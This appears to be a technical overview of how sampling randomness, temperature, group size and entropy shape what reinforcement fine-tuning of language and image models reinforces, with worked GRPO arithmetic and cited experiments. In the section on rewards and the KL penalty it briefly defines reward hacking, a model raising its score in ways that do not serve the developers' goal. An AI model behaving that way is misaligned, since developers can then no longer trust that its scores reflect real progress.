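# How exploration noise during reinforcement fine-tuning shapes which behaviors get reinforced

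## What is exploration noise, and where does it enter reinforcement fine-tuning?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a generative model produces outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it on language models, for example to improve mathematical reasoning, and on the diffusion and flow models that generate images and video. In standard reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns only from its own outputs, so those outputs have to differ from one another. Exploration noise is the randomness that makes them differ.

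In a language model, most of the noise comes from drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from probabilities the model computes. In an image model, it comes from the random array that generation starts with and, in many training methods, from random numbers added during generation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

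### One prompt, one group of rollouts

Given a prompt such as a math problem whose answer is 42, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts. The number of rollouts per prompt is the group size, G. A scoring program gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is 42 and 0 otherwise. The trainer turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than the rest of its group. It then changes the model's weights slightly to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The trainer repeats this process with new prompts, sampling from the updated model.

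Yang and colleagues describe a language model's token-by-token writing as a chain of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, whereas in a game or a robotics task the environment can also respond unpredictably. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

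The trainer wants to raise the expected reward $J$. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with reward $R(x,y)$, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the standard policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot R(x,y) \,\big]$$

For each output the policy generates, the trainer finds the change in weights that would make that output more likely, multiplies the change by the output's reward, and averages the results. It can't list every possible answer to a mathematics problem, so it averages over the few it sampled, and an answer that wasn't sampled adds nothing.

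Raw rewards make a noisy signal, so most methods first subtract a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network to save memory and computation, and used the group's own average instead. This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

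$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose G is 4 and only the first rollout gets the problem right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four had been right, the correct ones would each get +0.58 and the lone failure −1.73. Whichever outcome is rarer in the group gets the larger push. Some versions leave out the division: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later report from the same company, subtracts only the mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the first case.

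If all four rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 when all four succeed. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the rewards then supply no gradient for that prompt. Its remedy is a buffer that keeps only samples with nonzero advantages and delays the update until the buffer is full. GRPO therefore needs variation within the group that changes the score. Four wrong answers with different wording still have advantages of 0 if they all receive the same reward.

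The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the other rollouts in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question.

The update gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rollout reaches a correct answer through a faulty step, the faulty step is reinforced too. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction within one batch, which limits how far a single lucky group can move the model.

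### Rewards and the KL penalty

The answer-checking program above gives a verifiable reward, a score that comes from a fixed rule. Running code against its tests or checking that a response follows a required format also gives a verifiable reward. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no rule exists, developers often use a learned reward model, a network that scores new outputs after being trained on pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers can also prompt a language model to judge outputs.

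A verifiable reward can give partial credit. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model to draw the right number of objects. The reward was 1 minus the size of the miscount as a fraction of the number requested. If a prompt asks for four clocks and a group of four images shows four, three, five and two, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The images with three and five clocks are neither reinforced nor discouraged, though the same images could be reinforced in a worse group or discouraged in a better one.

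Both kinds of reward can fail to capture what the developers wanted, and a model can raise its score in ways that do not serve the goal. This is reward hacking. One common restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer subtracts from the objective a multiple $\beta$ of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

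where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new one shifts weight to outputs that the old one rarely produced. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Practice has since become more varied: according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a weak penalty or none at all can work better in some domains, mathematics among them. In both of these systems the trainer estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, so the restraint also depends on what the sampler happened to produce.

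### The sources of randomness

Several separate factors determine which rollouts end up in a group. Truncation is one of them, even though it removes randomness, because it acts on the same step as token sampling.

| Source | Kind of model | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | language | sampling temperature, T |
| Truncation of unlikely tokens | language | a cutoff (top-k, top-p or min-p) |
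| Initial noise | diffusion and flow | a fixed Gaussian distribution |
| Injected noise | diffusion and flow, with an SDE sampler | noise level, a |
| Noise in the weights | so far mainly language | size of the perturbation |
| Finite number of rollouts | all | group size, G |

#### Tokens: temperature, entropy and truncation

At each position a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. Sampling turns logits into probabilities. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$,

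$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

where T is the temperature. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 2 they are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the least likely token appears about twice as often. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks the top token every time, and the rollouts for a prompt become identical.

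*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) traces temperature sampling to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues. It proposes replacing the hand-set temperature with a second, learned policy that picks a temperature for each token based on the model's internal state. Yang and colleagues have reservations about using temperature for exploration because it varies individual tokens, and a model can word a proof in many ways while following the same strategy.

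Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

For the three tokens above, the sampler's entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.83 at T = 1, 1.02 at T = 2 and 0.44 at T = 0.5. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10, reached when all are equally likely. The sampler's entropy is different from the model's. Raising T spreads out the samples immediately but doesn't change the model's weights. Policy entropy, which researchers usually plot during training, describes the model's own distribution. For example, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measure it before every update on one fixed response to each of 64 held-out prompts. When policy entropy falls until the rollouts are nearly the same, researchers call this entropy collapse.

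Truncation removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p drops tokens whose probability is below some fraction of the top token's. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Most of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at any given position, and a long answer gives the sampler many chances to pick one of them, even if each is unlikely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore recommends truncation in training, so that extremely unlikely tokens do not become targets for the update.

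Truncation gives every token outside the kept set a probability of exactly zero in the rollouts, however useful the token might have been. It also means that the rollouts come from the truncated distribution while the trainer updates the full one, and this mismatch can destabilize training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them in the trainer as well. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses a simpler fix, turning truncation off, with T at 1.

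Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers and found that most also default to T = 1 without truncation. One exception, ROLL, uses T = 0.95, top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. The settings developers actually use are harder to find out, because 50 of the 105 technical reports and recipes in the same survey do not disclose their training sampler. This gap is relevant when interpreting the published experiments, which mostly use open and fairly small models. Wang and colleagues trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Lochab and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 7 billion.

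#### Noise in the weights

Sampling with temperature makes an independent random choice at each token, so a model might be nudged toward an unusual approach in one line and back to the usual one in the next. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) instead adds noise to the model's weights before it generates a rollout. The perturbed model writes the whole answer, so any change in its tendencies lasts throughout. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also perturbs the weights. It argues that token-level noise can force the sampler into unlikely, low-quality text, while a model with slightly different weights still works and may write something coherent and new. Its method adjusts the noise during training, and one variant computes advantages separately for each perturbed copy before combining them in a single update.

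#### Images: initial noise and injected noise

A diffusion or flow model starts with an array of random numbers, the initial noise, and turns it into an image over a series of denoising steps. In a flow model, a network trains on mixtures of real images and noise. If $x_0$ is an image and $x_1$ is noise, the mixture at time $t$ is $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts with noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity backward to an image at $t = 0$.

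An ODE (ordinary differential equation) sampler follows the network's prediction exactly, so the same prompt and initial noise give the same image every time. An SDE (stochastic differential equation) sampler adds new random noise at each step and corrects the direction of travel to compensate. Two runs from the same initial noise then end in different images, but for the original model the overall distribution of images does not change. The noise level, a, sets how much randomness is added at each step.

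Policy gradients require the probability of an output, but the exact probability of a finished image is intractable. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by treating denoising as a sequence of decisions, following a derivation by Fan and Lee from the same year. The state is the prompt, the current time and the partly denoised image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when a scoring function grades the finished image. Random steps are useful here because each one is drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose center the network computes, so its exact probability is easy to calculate. The policy gradient then treats denoising steps much as it treats tokens.

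The method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and one of its test rewards was the size of the image file after compression. Captions almost never mention file size, so a user cannot reliably ask for it in a prompt, but the trainer can reward it.

Flow models normally use ODE samplers, which do not fit the scheme. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for switching to an SDE sampler in Flow-GRPO. Step probabilities take a lot of computation when the steps are deterministic, and the only randomness left is in the initial noise, which they consider too little exploration. Results from *Flow-Factory*, a software framework by Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026), cast some doubt on the second reason. The framework includes two methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, that build the reward into a training objective close to the model's original one and need no step probabilities. These methods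 can train on images from an ODE sampler, where all the variety within a group comes from the initial noise, and their rewards also rose steadily in the framework's tests. So only certain algorithms for reinforcement fine-tuning on images need injected noise.

With images, as with text, a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps contributed to it. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) notes that the standard method assigns the same final advantage to every denoising step. Early steps settle the layout and late steps refine the details, but a good score reinforces the random draws at both equally.

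### Noise in training and noise at deployment

The noise discussed so far acts during training, where it influences how the weights change. A finished model also has sampling settings, which affect its outputs but not its weights. Developers choose these separately from the training settings, and the two often differ. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested all of their 9-billion-parameter models with truncated sampling, including those trained without it. Liu and colleagues trained with 10 denoising steps per image to save computation, then tested with the usual 40.

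Developers of image models can train with an SDE sampler, which adds noise during sampling so the model explores, then deploy with an ODE sampler, which adds none and is faster and more consistent. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the improvement from training remains after this switch. In theory, the two samplers produce the same distribution of images before fine-tuning, but this is not guaranteed afterward because training rewards only finished images from the noisy sampler. In one DDPO experiment, the base model scored 0.32 on ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference. After training at a standard noise level, it scored 0.92 with the noisy sampler and 0.84 with the deterministic one. Most of the improvement carried over, but a reward curve recorded during training would have overstated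 the deployed model's score.

### Behaviors that never appear in a sample

Pass@k is a standard measure of what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt, about 8% for eight and about 47% for 64.

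The same arithmetic applies to a group of rollouts, with G in place of k. If a correct approach turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 will contain it about 0.6% of the time. In the other 99.4% of groups, the approach earns no reward, so the trainer cannot distinguish it from outputs that would have failed. According to Lochab and colleagues, solutions much rarer than about one over the group size receive effectively no gradient signal and can become rarer still as the sampled ones become more likely. DeepSeek's engineers applied a similar idea to one set of synthetic tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, keeping only those with a nonzero pass@100. This left 4,417 tasks that the model could already solve at least occasionally.

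A behavior that is never sampled cannot be directly reinforced, but training can still change it indirectly. When the trainer makes a failed token less likely, the lost probability goes to other tokens, including some that never appeared. All outputs also depend on the same weights, so learning to check the arithmetic in one problem may make checking more common in others. These side effects can help or hurt an unsampled behavior regardless of its merit, because it was never scored. With more noise, more of these behaviors get sampled and scored, but so do many more failures, so whether more noise is worthwhile depends on what the extra samples contain.

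## How does chance in sampling decide which behavior is reinforced?

A behavior with probability $p$ appears at least once in a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$, by the pass@k arithmetic from section 1. With $G = 8$, a 1% behavior appears in 7.7% of groups and a 0.1% behavior in 0.8%, so on average the first takes about 13 groups to appear and the second about 125. Few training runs repeat a prompt that often. Lochab and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 math problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem in each pass, so a solution that stays at 1% on one of those problems has about a 15% chance of appearing during training.

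The chance that a behavior appears in a group of G samples falls gradually around the threshold probability of 1/G. For G = 8, the threshold is 12.5%, and a behavior with exactly that probability appears in about 66% of groups. A behavior with a tenth of that probability appears in about 10% of groups, and one with a hundredth appears in 1%.

Sampling temperature changes $p$ itself. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at one point in an answer, and the odds against the rarer one are 99 to 1 at T = 1. Dividing the logits by T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so they fall to about 21 to 1 at T = 1.5 and increase to about 2,100 to 1 at T = 0.6.

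| T | Probability of the rarer token | Chance that it appears in 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 31% |

The trainer would need about 36 rollouts at T = 1, or about 770 at T = 0.6, to reach the same 31% without raising the temperature. The example overstates the benefit of high temperature, because the only option that high temperature boosts here is one that might be useful. In a real vocabulary, it also boosts the useless tokens that truncation is meant to remove.

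Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, apply the same arithmetic to all the options at one position. If G rollouts reach that position, the expected number of different tokens they choose is

$$\sum_v \big(1 - (1-p_v)^G\big)$$

When four tokens each have a probability of 25%, eight rollouts sample 3.6 different tokens on average. When one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the average is 1.2. In the second case, most rollouts continue from the same text, so adding more rollouts adds little variety.

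### How a small lead grows

The trainer keeps sampling after it discovers a behavior, and each update changes the odds for the next round of sampling. Lochab and colleagues describe this process as a four-step cycle. They consider a prompt with several correct solutions, treat each solution as a single unit with its own logit, and give every correct rollout the same positive advantage, $A^+$.

The cycle starts with sampling bias. A solution with probability $\pi$ appears $G\pi$ times in an average group, so if two correct solutions have probabilities of 40% and 20%, they appear 3.2 and 1.6 times in eight rollouts. Next comes gradient amplification: each appearance earns the same advantage, so the first solution collects twice the total push of the second. The ratio between them then diverges. For correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ and an effective learning rate $\eta$, the expected change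 in one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta \, A^+ G \,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

The larger one solution's lead over the other, the faster it grows. If $\eta A^+ G$ is 0.1 and the two solutions have probabilities of 40% and 20%, an update adds 0.02 to the log-ratio, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.04. Once they reach 70% and 10%, an update adds 0.06 to the log-ratio.

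Lochab and colleagues call the last step irreversible pruning. Once the trailing solution's probability falls well below 1/G, it is rarely sampled, receives almost no reward, and loses probability as the other solutions gain it. "Irreversible" is a little strong, since a softmax never gives an output zero probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound in which the average size of a solution's own update shrinks in proportion to its probability. This fits a gradual loss better, with recovery becoming slower and less likely but never impossible.

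The formula gives an expected change of zero when two solutions are tied, but sampling soon breaks such ties. If a group contains nine correct rollouts and three solutions are equally probable, the rollouts split three, three and three only 8.5% of the time. In the other cases, some solutions are reinforced more than others, and from then on the expected change favors them.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, a probability model. The urn holds balls of several colors, one for each correct solution. At each step, a few balls are drawn and returned, and more are added in the proportions just drawn. Colors drawn early become easier to draw later, so the final mix depends heavily on luck at the start. The comparison is useful, but the four-step cycle favors an early leader more strongly than the urn does. In the simplest urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball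 and gains one ball per draw, red's expected share stays at one half, and its final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An early lead in this urn tends to last but doesn't grow on average, whereas in the four-step cycle the leader's share also tends to increase.

The team checked the cycle on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, where they could read every probability exactly. They ran 300 GRPO updates from each of three starting points, with five random seeds for each. When the correct outputs began in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened from a much milder 1.5:1.2:1. From an exactly equal start, every run still collapsed onto one correct output, but which one was arbitrary. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two dominated in one each. The total probability of a correct output stayed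 high throughout, so a plot of accuracy would not have shown that the other correct outputs were being lost.

### Reward differences and luck

The reward didn't favor any of those winners. When every correct output earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is the total probability of being correct, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers. Lochab and colleagues therefore propose adding an explicit preference for an even spread.

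Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the drift doesn't even need sampling noise, once some outcome is ahead. They study a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, as if the group were infinitely large. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i, p_j$ and advantages $a_i, a_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

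An outcome's advantage, which measures how good it is compared with the policy's average, is multiplied by the outcome's current probability. When two outcomes have equal advantages, the more common one therefore increases its lead over the other.

The same equation implies that a better solution can lose ground to a worse one. Suppose a common solution has probability 50% and reward 0.8, a rare one has probability 1% and reward 1, and the remaining attempts fail with reward 0. The average reward is 0.41. The common solution's term is 0.5 × 0.39, or 0.195, and the rare one's is 0.01 × 0.59, or about 0.006, so the common solution pulls ahead at first even though it scores lower. Later, when it dominates, its advantage shrinks to nearly zero and the exact gradient favors the better solution. But by then, the better solution may no longer appear in a trainer's eight rollouts. So besides breaking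 ties, chance in sampling can determine whether a difference in reward affects training.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) disagrees about the systematic drift, arguing that under GRPO only sampling noise changes the ratio between two correct solutions. In its model, each output's probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate set by its advantage. Two correct solutions have the same advantage, so they grow at the same rate and their ratio stays constant on average. The paper compares the effect of the noise to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival can take over a small population by luck. Larger batches reduce the noise, but given enough time it still leaves the policy with a few solutions. By contrast, the paper's equations for STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own correct reasoning, do give the more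 common solution a systematic advantage.

The two accounts differ over the extra factor of $p$, which appears when the trainer takes plain gradient steps on separate logits, as in the models of Sinha and colleagues and of Lochab and colleagues. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar measure steps directly on the probabilities, and the factor cancels. The toy experiment's results fit a systematic drift better than luck alone. Under luck alone, a solution's chance of taking over equals its starting share, which was about 41% for the leader in the 1.5:1.2:1 runs, so five wins out of five would have a probability of about 1%. But the experiment's policy had a separate logit for each output, so it was built to follow the equations with the extra factor. A language model's weights match neither description, and which is closer is an open question.

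### What changes in a real network

The simple model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including changes in $A^+$. A group with identical rewards gives no update, as in section 1's example with four failures or four successes. At G = 8, this happens to 0.8% of groups when the policy solves a problem half the time, 43% when it solves it 90% of the time, and 92% when it solves it 99% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and G = 8 that the share of groups without an update rose toward one as the policy mastered more prompts.

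This slows the collapse. For Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, d'Aliberti and colleagues derive the average update exactly. It follows from their result that the drift between two correct solutions is proportional to

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,(1-P)\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

where $P$ is the total probability of a correct answer. When failures become rare, $1-P$ approaches zero and the drift nearly stops. In the idealized model the leader still takes everything in the end, but a real run may finish long before that. A policy that masters a prompt quickly could therefore keep some of its alternatives, at least as far as updates on that prompt are concerned.

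An unsampled solution can also gain probability when some of the sampled answers are wrong. Suppose seven rollouts give the same wrong answer, which has a 90% probability, and an eighth gives a correct answer with a 5% probability. The update lowers the wrong answer's logit by as much as it raises the correct one's. Because the wrong answer started with far more probability, lowering its logit frees more probability than raising the correct answer's logit takes up, so every answer missing from the group gains a little.

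How much probability an unsampled option gains depends on how likely it already is. Peng and colleagues show that when the trainer penalizes a token other than the most likely one, the most likely token gains most of the lost probability. When they trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on failed rollouts alone, probability still concentrated on the top tokens, though more slowly than under ordinary GRPO.

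#### Shared weights

The biggest difference from the simple model is that a network doesn't have a separate logit for each solution to each prompt, so training on a rollout from one problem also changes the odds of solutions to others.

The benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues gives evidence of this on real language models. Its problems include graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. Each problem has several correct solutions that earn the same reward, and a program identifies which one an answer uses. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods in five kinds of task, then measured how often two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions. That rate fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

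The test problems did not appear in training. If every prompt had its own set of logits, as in the toy experiment, training would not have changed the answers to these problems. The model must have learned a more general preference, such as one for a certain kind of program, and applied it to the test problems.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) isolated the effect with mazes. The scorer accepted only one sequence of moves for each maze, so the policy had no alternative correct solutions to lose. Yet pass@k, the share of mazes solved within k attempts, dropped early in training for large k. By the end, ordinary GRPO solved between 66% and 76% of mazes on a single attempt, depending on group size, and between 67% and 77% within 256 attempts, so the extra attempts hardly helped on mazes it failed the first time. Updates on some mazes had apparently made the policy's attempts at others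 less varied.

Scaling down the updates from groups with many successes improved results, and pass@256 then ranged from 76% to 97%. Continued training on mazes the policy could already solve seems to have caused some of the damage to its performance on the others, though the experiment did not trace how individual updates on one maze affected another.

Shared weights can also make an unsampled behavior more likely. In one experiment, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored only the first correct solution found for each training prompt and kept training the model on it. The chance that two correct answers to a test problem differed rose from 0.4% to 22%. This may be because different prompts contributed different kinds of solutions and the shared weights retained them all.

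### Does a larger group help?

A larger group makes discovery more likely but barely changes the average drift. In the formula for Dr. GRPO above, group size enters only through $(G-1)/G$, which rises from 0.88 at G = 8 to 0.97 at G = 32, so the larger group has slightly more drift per update. (The formula of Lochab and colleagues contains a full factor of G because they add up the rollouts' contributions instead of averaging them.) A larger group does reduce noise, including the accidental imbalances that break ties.

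Plyusov and colleagues look at single groups instead of averages. They ask how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a rare correct solution. If the policy succeeds with total probability $\mu$ and the rare solution accounts for $\tau$ of that, the probability is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution. The other two subtract the cases where every rollout succeeds without it or every rollout fails, since those groups give no update. If the policy solves a problem half the time and 1% of its rollouts use a rare correct approach, the chance that a group gives an update but misses that approach is 49% for G = 2, 92% for G = 8, 72% for G = 32 and 8% for G = 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare approach. Groups of the size that most developers have the compute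 to run tend to reinforce only the common approach.

The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on relatively few of them. Nearly all correct outputs kept their probability when the group size was 131,072 rollouts, more than the number of possible outputs.

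The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems at five group sizes. The last column below shows how much less likely the model became to produce a fixed set of correct answers that were already rare before training. Higher numbers mean a larger drop in likelihood.

| G | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
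| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Before training, the model had a pass@1 of 10.9% and a pass@256 of 70.5%. Plyusov and colleagues suggest that G = 2 preserved rare answers because many of its groups produced no update, so the policy changed slowly. That may be part of the reason, but the policy still changed enough at G = 2 to gain almost as much in pass@1 as at G = 8. These results come from one model and one sweep, and the formula can't predict where the low point will fall for another model.

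Other experiments give less reason to expect much from a moderate increase in G. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised G from 16 to 24, the chance that two correct answers differed rose from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the change in each task was small enough to be noise. This isn't surprising, because the increase raises the chance of sampling at least once an alternative that has a 1% probability only from 15% to 21%. For an alternative whose probability has already fallen to 0.01%, the chance stays below 0.3%.

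*Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change, from 8 rollouts to 32. Pass@1 rose in all three models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. At the checkpoints with the best pass@1, pass@128 rose from 56.5% to 58.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fell from 81.4% to 80.3% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over the whole of training, however, the paper reports that the larger Qwen model benefited and the smaller one sometimes did worse.

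Which problems get the extra rollouts may matter more than how many rollouts there are. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that every update favors what the policy already does, so this bias alone can't explain why some updates expand the set of problems a model can solve and others only narrow its answers. A single success in eight rollouts usually means that the model would solve the problem within 256 attempts anyway, since even a 2% success rate per attempt gives it a 99% chance of doing so. The paper reports that most updates in standard training still go to such problems, from the first pass through the data.

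Yang, Guo and their coauthors gave the additional rollouts to hard problems instead. Their trainer samples a small group of rollouts to estimate a problem's difficulty, then adds more where few or none succeeded, up to a total of 32. The version that most favors the hardest problems reached a pass@128 of 82.1% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83.5% with the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 79.9% and 80.3% when every problem got 32 rollouts. Part of that gap may come from checkpoint selection, because they chose checkpoints by pass@128 for their own method and by pass@1 for the comparison runs.

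## What does sampling temperature change when a language model is trained?

Raising the sampling temperature makes rare tokens more common without the extra compute that more rollouts require. But it affects every token, and a long answer may contain a few points where an unusual choice would help and thousands where it would be a mistake.

### Small slips in long answers

Suppose an answer has 2,000 tokens and a single wrong token ruins it. If the sampler picks a wrong token 0.01% of the time, about 82% of answers ($0.9999^{2000}$) contain no wrong tokens. At an error rate of 0.1%, only 14% do.

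A moderate rise in temperature is enough to cause that change. If each position has one wrong token, with odds of 9,999 to 1 against it at T = 1, the odds shrink to about 1,000 to 1 at T = 1.33. Suppose the answer also contains one fork where the model takes a promising approach only 1% of the time at T = 1.

| T | Takes the rare approach | Contains no slip | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32% | 98% | 0.31% |
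| 1 | 1% | 82% | 0.82% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 63% | 0.95% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 40% | 0.84% |
| 1.33 | 3.1% | 14% | 0.43% |

The last column peaks near T = 1.1. At T = 1.33, the model takes the rare approach three times as often as at T = 1, but only half as many answers both take it and avoid every slip. The penalty grows if the same total risk is spread over many wrong tokens. With a hundred wrong tokens at each position, the slip rate at T = 1.33 is about 0.3%, and 0.2% of answers avoid every slip. Mistakes do less harm in real models, which can correct them later in the answer, but longer answers still leave less room to raise the temperature.

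The right temperature also depends on how sharp the policy already is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a base model's accuracy dropped above T = 1, as its text became more random and less coherent, while a model trained with reinforcement stayed fairly stable. On one set of competition problems at T = 0.6, the trained model's output had an entropy of 0.22, compared with about 0.47 for the base model. The trained model had to run at T = 0.9 to match that higher entropy. So a fixed temperature adds less variety as training sharpens the policy.

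### Why entropy falls during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the sharpening in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on math and programming and did nothing to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for more than 90% of both.

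In these runs, accuracy $R$ followed policy entropy $H$ closely along a curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The formula caps accuracy at $b - a$, which the policy reaches when its entropy is zero. With made-up values of $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.7, accuracy would be 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.3 and 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy gains reward by using up entropy, and that further training helps little once the entropy runs out.

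They also derive why entropy falls. For a softmax policy, a small update changes the entropy at one position by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.325. Reinforcing the common option until the split is 91 to 9 lowers it to 0.303, while reinforcing the rare one until the split is 89 to 11 raises it to 0.347. Penalties have the opposite effects: penalizing a common token raises entropy, and penalizing a rare one lowers it.

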